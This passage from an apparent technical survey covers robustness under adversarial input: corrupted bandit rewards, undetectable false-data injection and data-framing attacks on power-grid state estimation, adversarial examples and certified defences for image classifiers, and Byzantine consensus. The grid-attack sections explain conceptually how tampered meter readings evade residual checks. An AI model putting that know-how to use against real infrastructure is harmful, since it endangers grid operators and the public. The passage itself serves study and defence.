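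A good Brier score gives no such guarantee. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A user can bet on rain, winning 0.9 if it rains and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or bet on a dry day, winning 0.1 if it is dry and losing 0.9 if it rains. Following the forecasts earns this user 0.3 a day on average, but always betting on rain earns 0.4.

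Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest regret that any such user could have. They give a randomised forecaster that keeps this error to order √*T* when the opponent fixes the weather in advance. Such an opponent can force a larger error under ordinary calibration, so a forecaster concerned only with users' decisions does better to minimise regret directly. This answers only part of the objection. If it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50% leaves every user with zero regret, because the benchmark doesn't use the pattern either. Low regret means that trusting the forecasts is little worse than knowing the average, and a user who wants to exploit a pattern still needs a forecaster who can find it.

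### Learning by acting

An agent that learns by acting sees only the results of the options it tries. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines. Suppose a service recommends one of two restaurants to each of a million users. One pleases 60% of its visitors and the other 40%, but the service doesn't know which is which. Its regret is how many fewer users it pleases than it would have by always recommending the better one.

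In arm elimination, a standard method, the agent tries the options in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each one's average reward. After *n* tries of an option, its interval extends about √(ln(*T*)/*n*) to either side. The agent drops an option once its whole interval lies below another's. In a related method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), the agent always picks the option whose interval reaches highest. If the rewards are random and their averages differ by Δ, both methods identify the better option after about log(*T*)/Δ² tries, so their regret is of order log(*T*)/Δ.

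That efficiency makes them easy to fool, as *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) explains. Suppose a competitor fakes about 67 reviews, so that the first 56 visits to the better restaurant all look bad and the first 56 to the other all look good. The two intervals then no longer overlap, and the service permanently drops the better restaurant. A million honest reviews could outweigh the 67 false ones, but the service never collects them because it no longer sends anyone there. As a result, about 200,000 users miss a good meal they would otherwise have had.

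Lykouris and colleagues measure the total corruption *C* by adding up the largest change to any option's reward in each round. Their algorithm runs several copies of arm elimination in layers and chooses one at random in each round. A layer that the agent uses in 1% of rounds learns slowly, but on average it receives only 1% of the corruption. When a slow layer drops an option, all the faster ones have to drop it too. The agent doesn't need to know *C*, and its regret grows in proportion to *C*. The opponent may know the agent's probabilities but not its current choice, so the agent again needs private randomness.

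*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, a method in which the agent never drops an option for good. BARBAR works in periods of increasing length, and in each one the agent tries less often the options that looked worse in the period before. Because the agent relies only on results from that previous period, early corruption soon loses its effect, and corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

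If the opponent chooses every reward, the agent can use a method such as Exp3, which picks at random in every round but gives higher probabilities to options that have done well. The table compares the regret bounds for *K* = 2 options, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The examples use a million rounds, Δ = 0.2 and *C* = 100.

| Rewards | Method | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
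| Random | UCB or arm elimination | log(*T*)/Δ | 70 |
| Random with corruption *C* | Arm elimination | up to Δ*T* | 200,000 |
| Random with corruption *C* | Layered elimination | (*KC* + log *T*)/Δ | 1,100 |
| Random with corruption *C* | BARBAR | *KC* + log(*T*)/Δ | 270 |
| All chosen by an opponent | Exp3 | √(*KT*) | 1,400 |

An agent that always used Exp3 would be safe in every row, but when the rewards are random its guarantee is about 20 times worse than UCB's. "Best of both worlds" algorithms remove the need to choose between the two. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) defines their guarantee as regret of order log *T* if the rewards are random and √*T* if an opponent chooses them, without the agent needing to know which is the case. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) credits the first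 such algorithm to Bubeck and Slivkins in 2012 and the well-known Tsallis-INF to Zimmert and Seldin in 2019. When an opponent chooses the rewards, regret is measured against the best single option under those rewards, so an agent with low regret still earns little if the opponent gave every option low rewards.

Gupta and colleagues objected that these algorithms treat slightly corrupted rewards as if an opponent had chosen them all. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites later, better bounds, in which corruption adds only a term proportional to √*C* to the regret, for problems where each option's reward is a linear function of known features. Lykouris and colleagues had proved that any method with regret of order log *T* on random rewards can suffer regret that grows in proportion to *C*. The results differ because that proof concerns losses that occur with a fixed probability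 in a single run, while best-of-both-worlds bounds usually concern the average over runs, where lucky runs offset bad ones. An operator who runs the system only once should probably give more weight to the result from Lykouris and colleagues.

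## Power-grid meters and image classifiers

A power-grid control centre and a program that labels photographs both draw a conclusion from many numbers at once. Random errors in those numbers spread over all directions, so most of their effect either cancels out or makes the numbers visibly inconsistent. An opponent can put all the error they are able to introduce into the most damaging direction, which is one that leaves no inconsistency in the grid's numbers, or the shortest route to a different label for a photograph.

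### How a control centre checks its meters

Engineers estimate the state of a grid from meters on its lines and at its junctions, which they call buses. In a common linear approximation, the state consists of one voltage angle for each bus, relative to a reference bus. The power flowing along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The model is

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the *m* meter readings, x lists the *n* unknown angles, H is a table of how each reading depends on each angle, and e is random meter error. Least squares chooses the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual ones. If W gives more accurate meters more weight, the solution is

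x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. If their weighted squares add up to more than random error would normally produce, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

Suppose a grid has three buses, A, B and C, with a line between each pair and A as the reference. In suitable units, the flow from B to A equals B's angle, the flow from C to A equals C's angle, and the flow from B to C equals B's angle minus C's. The true angles are 5 and 3, and the meter on each line has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With three meters and two unknowns, the only consistency check is that the first reading should equal the sum of the other two.

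| | B to A | C to A | B to C | Estimated angles of B and C | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 and 3.0 | 0.03 |
| One faulty meter | 8.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 and 4.0 | 3.63 |
| Opponent with two meters | 8.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 0.03 |

An alarm threshold of 0.066 gives false alarms 1% of the time. The single faulty meter produces a value 55 times that threshold. The opponent moves B's angle further from the truth than the faulty meter does, but leaves the residuals the same as they are with ordinary errors.

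### Errors that leave no trace

The opponent in the last row added 3 to the first and third readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if B's angle rose by 3. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works in any grid under the linear model. Suppose the opponent picks a false change c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The least-squares estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residuals become

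(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false readings match what untampered meters with the same random errors would have given if the state had been x + c. The likelihood ratio between "the state is x and an opponent added Hc" and "the state is x + c" is therefore 1, so no test on these readings alone can distinguish the two cases. The control centre needs other information, such as readings from a meter the opponent can't tamper with or prior knowledge of which states are plausible.

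Random errors almost never take this form. The largest grid that Liu and colleagues simulated has 300 buses and 1,122 meters, which gives about 300 unknown angles and more than 800 independent consistency checks. An error in a random direction would on average leave about 73% of its squared size in the residuals. But an opponent who wanted to shift one angle by a chosen amount needed to alter only 10 meters in most cases, because each angle affects only the readings nearby.

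Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved in the journal version of the paper that an opponent who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an undetectable error. There are only *m* − *n* consistency checks, so the opponent has more numbers to adjust than conditions to meet. On the 300-bus grid, an ordinary computer took about 0.11 seconds to find an undetectable error that used at most four meters.

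The attack is harder in practice. The opponent has to know H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service, and has to tamper with meters, often inside guarded substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. A successful attack could be profitable. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, simulated a five-bus grid in which false readings made a line appear congested. The price of electricity at one bus rose from $15 to about $33 per megawatt-hour, so an opponent who had bought power elsewhere could sell it there at a profit.

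### When removing bad readings helps the opponent

When a control centre detects bad data, it usually discards the reading from the meter whose residual is largest relative to its normal variation, estimates the state again, and repeats this until the alarm stops. This works well for a single random fault in a grid with plenty of spare meters.

In the three-bus example, however, the faulty meter gives all three readings a residual of size 1.1, so the control centre can't tell which one is wrong. If it discards the reading from a working meter, the other two fit perfectly and the false one stays. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013) showed in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* how an opponent can exploit this in larger grids. The opponent chooses errors that give the largest possible residuals to meters it hasn't tampered with, so that the control centre discards those meters and keeps readings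 consistent with the false state.

To introduce an undetectable error, an attacker normally has to control a critical set, a group of meters without which the remaining readings no longer determine the grid's state. Kim and colleagues found that controlling about half of such a set can be enough if the control centre itself discards the other half. They checked 118 critical sets in a 14-bus grid and 290 in a 118-bus grid, and every one could be split into near-equal halves in a way that met their condition for the attack. The condition assumes very accurate meters, but the attack also worked in simulations with ordinary meter noise and the full nonlinear model.

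### Recovering the state from partly hostile sensors

*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives a general explanation of the factor of two in terms of codewords, as in the guessing game. Each possible state has its own list of true sensor readings. An opponent needs to alter only half of the readings on which two states differ to make the recorded list equally close to both.

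Suppose there are five sensors and any two are enough to determine the state. Two different states can then agree on at most one sensor, and some pair of states agrees on sensor 1 and differs on the other four. If the first of these is the true state, an opponent who controls sensors 4 and 5 can make them report the readings they would give in the second. Sensors 2 and 3 then support the first state, 4 and 5 support the second, and sensor 1 fits both. The agent cannot tell from the readings whether 4 and 5 are hostile or 2 and 3 are.

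An agent can recover the state exactly from noiseless readings when *s* sensors are hostile if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed. Mishra and colleagues call this condition sparse observability. If the *s* sensors had gone silent instead, the system would only need to stay observable without those *s*. The requirement is stricter for hostile sensors because the agent doesn't know which ones to ignore.

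Sensors that fail at random cause much less trouble than hostile ones, because their errors don't point to the same false state. Suppose an agent has 100 noiseless sensors, any two of which determine the state. If the failed sensors give independent random readings, any three sensors that agree on a state are almost certainly right, so the agent can tolerate 97 failures. An opponent can make the false readings agree with each other, so the agent can tolerate only 49 hostile sensors.

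When the honest sensors are also noisy, the agent has to distinguish an attack from random noise. Mishra and colleagues consider every group of sensors that would be left if *s* were hostile. For each group, they run a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a changing state from noisy readings, and check whether the readings stay consistent with the filter's estimate over a long period. They then use the estimate from any group that passes. That group may still contain hostile sensors, but it must also contain enough honest ones to determine the state, and an estimate that fits the honest readings can't be far off.

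In the long run, the average squared error is no larger than it would be if the agent had known from the start which sensors were hostile and ignored them, assuming the worst possible choice of hostile sensors. The main drawback is the amount of computation. The agent has to run 15,504 filters when 5 of 20 sensors are hostile, and about 17 trillion when 10 of 100 are.

This is a much better result than an agent can get from anonymous readings, because the agent knows which sensor each reading came from. Suppose 100 sensors each measure the same fixed quantity 10,000 times, and 10 of them are hostile. If the agent takes the median of all million readings, the opponent can shift it by 0.14 standard deviations. If the agent first averages each sensor's readings and then takes the median of the 100 averages, the shift is about 0.0014 standard deviations, because the honest averages are close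 together.

Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* that, for identical sensors, taking a trimmed mean of the sensors' averages makes the worst-case probability of a large error fall as fast as possible. They also showed that the agent loses nothing by keeping only each sensor's average, because a competent opponent can make a hostile sensor's raw readings look like ordinary noise around a false value.

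Both papers' guarantees depend on the opponent controlling the same sensors throughout. If the opponent can switch sensors between rounds, it can corrupt every sensor's average, and the guarantees fail. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) allows for such switching by limiting how far any one reading can move an estimate, in a system whose sensors also share their estimates. A loose limit lets the opponent distort estimates more, while a tight one discards more of the information in honest readings. Under certain conditions the filter keeps the error bounded, but the error need not disappear with more data.

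### Aimed and random changes to a picture

An image classifier treats a picture as a list of *d* numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, *d* = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label, usually a wrong one.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which calculates a score w·x + b for a picture x and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is positive. The pictures with a score of zero form a flat boundary. The distance from x to the boundary is

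r = |w·x + b| ÷ ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list w, the square root of the sum of its squares. An opponent who moves the picture straight towards the boundary needs a change of length *r*.

A random change of length ρ is mostly perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary. Its progress towards the boundary is ρ times the cosine of the angle between the change and that route. The squared cosines of the angles between any direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, and for a random direction all the axes are equivalent, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d*. Typical progress is therefore ρ/√*d*, and a random change has to be about √*d* times as long as the aimed one to reach the boundary. For the colour picture, √*d* is about 388.

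Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at a distance of 1. The opponent can cross it by changing each number by about 0.0026 on average, which is less than one of the 255 steps computers usually use to store brightness. Random noise of length 100 crosses it about once in 20,000 tries. Noise of length 388 crosses it 16% of the time, but its standard deviation is 1 per number, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

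*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the √*d* result for linear classifiers and gave an example of a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier. One kind of picture contains a vertical line and is very slightly brighter overall, while the other kind contains a horizontal line and is very slightly darker. A linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels and ignoring the line's direction. If the brightness offset is 0.001 per pixel, an opponent can flip the label by changing every pixel by just over 0.001. Random noise of that size would almost entirely cancel out in the sum.

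The gap depends on how one measures the size of a change. According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), it disappears if the classifier uses only one of the *d* numbers and the limit applies to the largest change in any of them. Under such a limit, the opponent's advantage comes from adding up many small changes, but here only one change can affect the result.

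The gap also depends on the noise being spread evenly. Franceschi and colleagues' formula covers correlated noise, and the gap shrinks as more of the noise lies along the classifier's sensitive direction. A cloud passing over the scene would darken all the pixels together, which is the change that makes the brightness classifier fail. Such accidents can do nearly as much damage as an opponent, so good results with independent pixel noise don't show that a classifier can withstand even natural errors.

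### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Modern classifiers are nonlinear, so their boundaries can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries and to an opponent who can combine only *m* randomly chosen directions. They call the resulting change semi-random noise. On average, *m* random directions capture a share *m*/*d* of the squared length of the shortest route to the boundary, so the opponent's best change must be about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the best change in any direction.

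| Change to a 224 by 224 colour picture | Length relative to a fully aimed change |
|---|---|
| Aimed, any direction allowed | 1 |
| Aimed within a random 1% of the dimensions | 10 |
| Aimed within 10 random directions | 123 |
| Random | 388 |

An opponent who can use only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as large, which may still be too small to notice. Restricting an opponent to random directions is a weak defence unless there are very few of them.

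The theorem covers curved boundaries only if the boundary between each relevant pair of labels is nearly flat. With 1% of the dimensions, the boundary must curve no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is roughly 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. The measured length then stays between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(*d*/*m*), apart from a factor that is close to 1 when *m* is large.

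Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. For *m* between 1% and 100% of *d*, the average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. They could not measure the curvature itself in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices of the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where the regions of three labels met. They also changed a network's label for a picture by adding a pattern made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated too faintly for a person to see.

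These networks had no defence against attacks, so the close agreement may not hold for networks trained to resist them. The basic pattern is common, though. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the boundaries of most networks as far from a typical picture in random directions and very close in a few particular ones.

### Adding noise on purpose

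Randomised smoothing uses random noise as a defence. The agent makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if the winning label has a share *p* of the votes, above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

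R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can make it lose. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof limits how much an opponent can reduce the winner's share by moving the picture a distance δ. The move shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share cannot fall far. It falls most when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, dropping to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ), which reaches one half when δ = R. The guarantee holds for any underlying classifier, however fragile, and against an opponent who knows everything about it.

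Randomness serves a different purpose here than it did for the forecaster, who had to keep each draw secret. Even an opponent who knew the noise distribution perfectly would find the votes just as hard to change, because averaging over widely spread noise prevents the result from changing abruptly.

The classifier has to recognise pictures through noise that is more than 160 times as long as the changes it protects against. A change of length 1.16 is about 0.003 per number in the colour picture, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per number and a total length of about 194. The classifier also has to label many noisy copies of each picture, because the agent can only estimate *p* by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the agent can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More certainty would take many more copies.

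Smoothing is especially weak when the opponent may change every number a little. If each brightness value may change by 4 steps out of 255, the total length of the change can reach 6.1. Certifying against a change that large with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the range from black to white.

Better classifiers have nonetheless made smoothing more useful. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of length 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

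### Whether ordinary errors explain adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to argue that adversarial examples are not mysterious. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a picture, where the noise has σ = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, it must lie 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the picture, although the noise has a length of about 39. Even if the boundary is curved, a theorem about normal distributions implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

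Reducing the error rate helps little. If the classifier mislabelled only one noisy copy in a billion, the distance to a flat boundary would still be only 0.60. On this view, a classifier that makes any measurable number of mistakes on noisy pictures will also make mistakes close to the original picture in some direction, and the way to fix adversarial examples is to make the classifier much more accurate on noisy pictures.

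One reply is that the argument gives only a maximum distance to the nearest error, and the actual distance may be far smaller. Right beside a picture, a classifier could have a pocket of errors so small that random noise would almost never hit it, and an opponent could still find it. An excellent result under noise therefore doesn't show that the unsmoothed classifier is safe. Smoothing avoids this problem because small pockets don't change the majority vote.

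Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly changed pictures so that a network would mislabel them, for instance dogs as cats, and then trained a new network on the changed pictures with the wrong labels. The new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the correct labels of unaltered pictures, much like the slight brightness offset in the line pictures.

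The two accounts are compatible. The argument from noise explains why any errors have to be nearby, and the experiment explains why training puts the boundary where it does. The experiment seems more useful for designing a defence, since it suggests that, to be robust, a classifier can't rely on some patterns that are accurate but easy to manipulate.

### Measured robustness

Most work on defences tests them against strong attacks. Such a test gives only a maximum for the classifier's accuracy under attack, because a better attack may lower it further, whereas a certificate gives a guaranteed minimum. The most successful defence has been adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures that an attack has just altered to fool it.

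A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary classifiers label nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a classifier that labeled 74% of pictures correctly under attack, 3 points above the previous best. They estimated that this accuracy would level off at about 90% with larger models and more data, and that people would do no better, because some of the permitted changes alter what a picture appears to show.

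A new defence's measured accuracy can fall sharply when attackers adapt to it. One defence, which combined a network's judgements of a picture at several resolutions and added noise, had appeared to keep 62% accuracy on the same test. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reduced this to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The defence's randomness had made it hard for earlier attacks to calculate the most damaging direction in which to change a picture, but had not removed that direction.

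## Networks that must agree when some members lie

The control centre of a power grid receives every meter reading directly. In a network without a centre, each member sees part of the evidence and learns the rest from other members, and they must all reach the same conclusion. For example, two flight computers that steer the same aircraft must not act on different airspeeds. An opponent who controls one member of such a network can attack in a new way, by telling different members different things.

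Computer scientists call it a crash when a member simply stops sending messages, and a Byzantine fault when a member may do anything, including sending different lies to different members.

### Members that stop and members that lie

In a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time, crashes are fairly harmless. A member that has sent nothing by the deadline must have stopped, so the others can go on without it. In an asynchronous network, where a message can take any amount of time, a silent member may only be slow. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, restate a theorem by Fischer and others that such a network cannot guarantee agreement if even one member may fail. (The theorem covers only deterministic procedures, and members that toss coins can get around it.)

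Many real networks are partially synchronous, which means that messages may be late for an unknown period but eventually arrive on time. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how many members a group needs to withstand f faulty ones:

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number may fail | 2f + 1 | impossible |
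| Byzantine, signed messages | any number may fail | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

A group needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes because a smaller group could split and make conflicting decisions. Suppose a group of four must be able to decide when two members have crashed. If messages between two pairs are delayed, each pair may conclude that the other has crashed, and the pairs may decide differently. With five members, every decision can require three votes. Any two sets of three share at least one member, who won't vote for both decisions.

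A lying member can vote for two conflicting decisions. If up to f members may lie, any two sets of voters large enough to make a decision must therefore share at least f + 1 members, so that at least one shared member is honest. The group must also be able to decide when f members are silent, so a group of n can require at most n − f votes. Two sets of that size may share as few as n − 2f members, which is at least f + 1 only if n is at least 3f + 1. Signatures don't lower this minimum, because a liar can sign two contradictory votes and each side may act before it sees the other vote.

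### Three generals and one traitor

Without signatures, the threshold is 3f + 1 even when every message arrives on time. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explain this with a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. Any one of the three may be a traitor. The lieutenants can talk to each other, and their procedure has to meet two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
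- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander gave.

The argument compares three situations.

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. The commander is loyal and orders both to retreat. Lieutenant 1 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 must retreat.
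3. The commander is a traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants are loyal and truthfully report what they heard.

In the third situation, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as in the first and so has to attack. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages as in the second and so has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants disagree, which breaks the first condition. No other way of reading the messages would help, because Lieutenant 1 can't distinguish the third situation from the first, and Lieutenant 2 can't distinguish it from the second.

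The result extends to larger groups. If nine generals could withstand three traitors, each of three generals could play the parts of three of the nine. One traitor among the three would then control at most three of the nine, so the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that settling for approximate agreement doesn't help. If three generals could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes despite one traitor, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and they could then reach the exact agreement already shown to be impossible.

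With four generals and at most one traitor, one round of comparing notes is enough. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they choose the same action. To withstand more traitors, the lieutenants need further rounds to compare what they heard about what others heard. With ten generals and three traitors, a single order takes 3,609 messages.

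Broken hardware can behave like the traitor by accident. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty unit that sends a weak signal, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1. The proof therefore matters even to engineers whose systems face no attackers, though accidental faults are seldom coordinated.

### How signatures change the result

The traitor in the first situation succeeds by misreporting what the commander said. Suppose every general signs each message, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and anyone can check it. Lieutenant 2 then cannot forge a "retreat" order from a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 sees only one signed order and obeys it.

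If the commander is the traitor and signs contradictory orders, each lieutenant forwards their order to the other. The two signed orders prove to both lieutenants that the commander is a traitor, so both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat". Without signatures, neither could tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant had lied.

Several traitors could still make the loyal lieutenants disagree by showing just one of them a second signed order at the last moment. To prevent this, everyone who passes on an order adds a signature, and the exchange runs for f + 1 rounds to handle up to f traitors. An order that arrives in the last round carries the signatures of f lieutenants. If there are two versions of the order, the commander is a traitor, so at most f − 1 lieutenants are. At least one of the signers is therefore loyal and has already sent that order to everybody. This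 works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach each other without going through a traitor.

A signature doesn't stop members from lying about what they have seen. If ten members report whether the enemy is moving, the procedure gives them all the same list of ten reports, but some of the reports may be false. For a majority vote on the list to be reliable, honest members have to outnumber the f liars, which takes 2f + 1 members. This is presumably why Lamport, in a comment on the earlier paper *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), gives 2f + 1 as the number needed with signatures. *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (2026) studies how quickly a network can settle such a question as its members collect more observations, when the liars can see each round of honest messages before sending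 their own. Its protocol spreads signed messages through a network of n members in n − 1 rounds.

In the same comment, Lamport complains that engineers often rule out signatures because secure ones take a lot of computation. If faults are random, a signature only has to be something a malfunction is unlikely to produce. A faulty processor that emits random bits would match a 32-bit check code about once in four billion tries. An opponent who knows how to compute the code could match it every time, so only a network with an opponent needs cryptographic signatures.

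### Averaging without the extremes

Members often have to agree on a number, such as a temperature, and the simplest method is for each to repeatedly average its own value with its neighbours' values. Suppose three members all average with each other, and two start at 0 and the third at 100. If the third started with a bad reading but follows the rule, they all settle at 33. If it never changes its value, the other two move to 33, 56, 70 and so on towards 100, so one member decides the result for the whole network.

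Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, study a trimmed version that belongs to a family called mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) algorithms. Each member assumes that at most f of its neighbours are hostile. In every round, it does the following:

1. Among the neighbours' values above its own, drop the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
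2. Among the values below its own, drop the f lowest in the same way.
3. Average what is left with its own value.

With f = 1, if a member at 20.0 receives reports of 19.8, 20.1, 20.3 and 500 from its neighbours, it drops 19.8 and 500 and moves to 20.1. A plain average would have moved it to 116.

A hostile member's value can survive the trimming only if it falls within the range of the honest members' values, so the honest values never leave the range in which they started. They may not reach the true average, because a hostile member can pretend to have started with a different value and then follow the rule perfectly, which nobody can detect.

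Zhang and Sundaram point out that a hostile member can exploit a rule under which each member ignores any neighbour whose value differs from its own by more than a fixed amount. The hostile member can wait until the others have nearly agreed, then stay just inside the limit and slowly pull them to any value it chooses.

Trimming can discard correct information when everyone is honest. If nine members of a fully linked group measure 0 and one correctly measures 100, the others drop the unusual value and all ten settle at 0 instead of the average, 10. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives a similar example for members that work together to find the best solution to a problem.

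### Why enough members may not be enough

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* restates the classical results that a network can reach agreement despite f Byzantine members if it has more than 3f members and splitting it requires removing more than 2f of them. The classical methods require every member to know the whole network and do a lot of computation. Trimmed averaging requires each member to know only its neighbours' values, but it places stricter requirements on how members are linked.

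Suppose a network has eight members in two groups of four, and each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Splitting this network requires removing at least four members, so it meets both classical conditions for f = 1. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 1. Each member of the first group hears 0 from the three others in its group and 1 from its partner, and drops the 1 as the highest value. Each member of the second group likewise drops the 0 as the lowest. No member ever changes its value, although all eight are honest. Two groups of a thousand with the same pattern of links would also be stuck.

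No member has enough neighbours in the other group for any of their information to survive the trimming. To capture this, Zhang and Sundaram define a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of members that don't overlap, at least one set contains a member with at least r neighbours outside that set. The eight-member network is only 1-robust, because everyone in both groups has just one neighbour outside their own group.

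Trimmed averaging is certain to work with up to f hostile members in every neighbourhood if the network is (2f + 1)-robust, and can fail if the network is not at least (f + 1)-robust. Between these levels, whether it works depends on the network, and it fails in some 2f-robust networks. Because the limit of f applies to each neighbourhood, a large network can withstand many hostile members in total.

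For f = 1, five fully linked members form a 3-robust network. It stays 3-robust as more members join if each newcomer links to at least three existing members. Determining the robustness of an existing network is much harder. Lee and Panagou (2025) note in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. They design networks that reach the maximum robustness, n/2 rounded up, with as few links as possible.

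Their paper also distinguishes Byzantine members, which can send different values to different neighbours, from members that may lie but must send all their neighbours the same value, as in a radio broadcast. With broadcast, nine suitably linked members can reach agreement by trimmed averaging even if four of them lie. If the liars are Byzantine, no method without signatures can withstand more than two among the nine.

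### Averaging beliefs

The members of a network may also want to know which of several hypotheses is true. Each gets a stream of private signals, and perhaps none could find the answer alone. A fully Bayesian member would have to infer what signals each neighbour had seen and whom that neighbour had listened to, which is usually impractical. In non-Bayesian social learning, each member instead applies Bayes' rule to its own signal and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs.

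A popular version uses the geometric average. With two hypotheses, a member that combines k beliefs, including its own, computes

new odds = likelihood ratio of its own signal × (product of the k odds)^(1/k).

When everyone follows the rule, all members become certain of the truth if the network connects everyone and, for every pair of hypotheses, at least one member receives signals that distinguish the two.

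A single liar can wreck this. Suppose a member and eight of its neighbours each give the truth a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and a ninth neighbour reports a probability of 10^−30. Leaving out any new signal, the combined odds are

(99^9 × 10^−30)^(1/10) ≈ 0.06,

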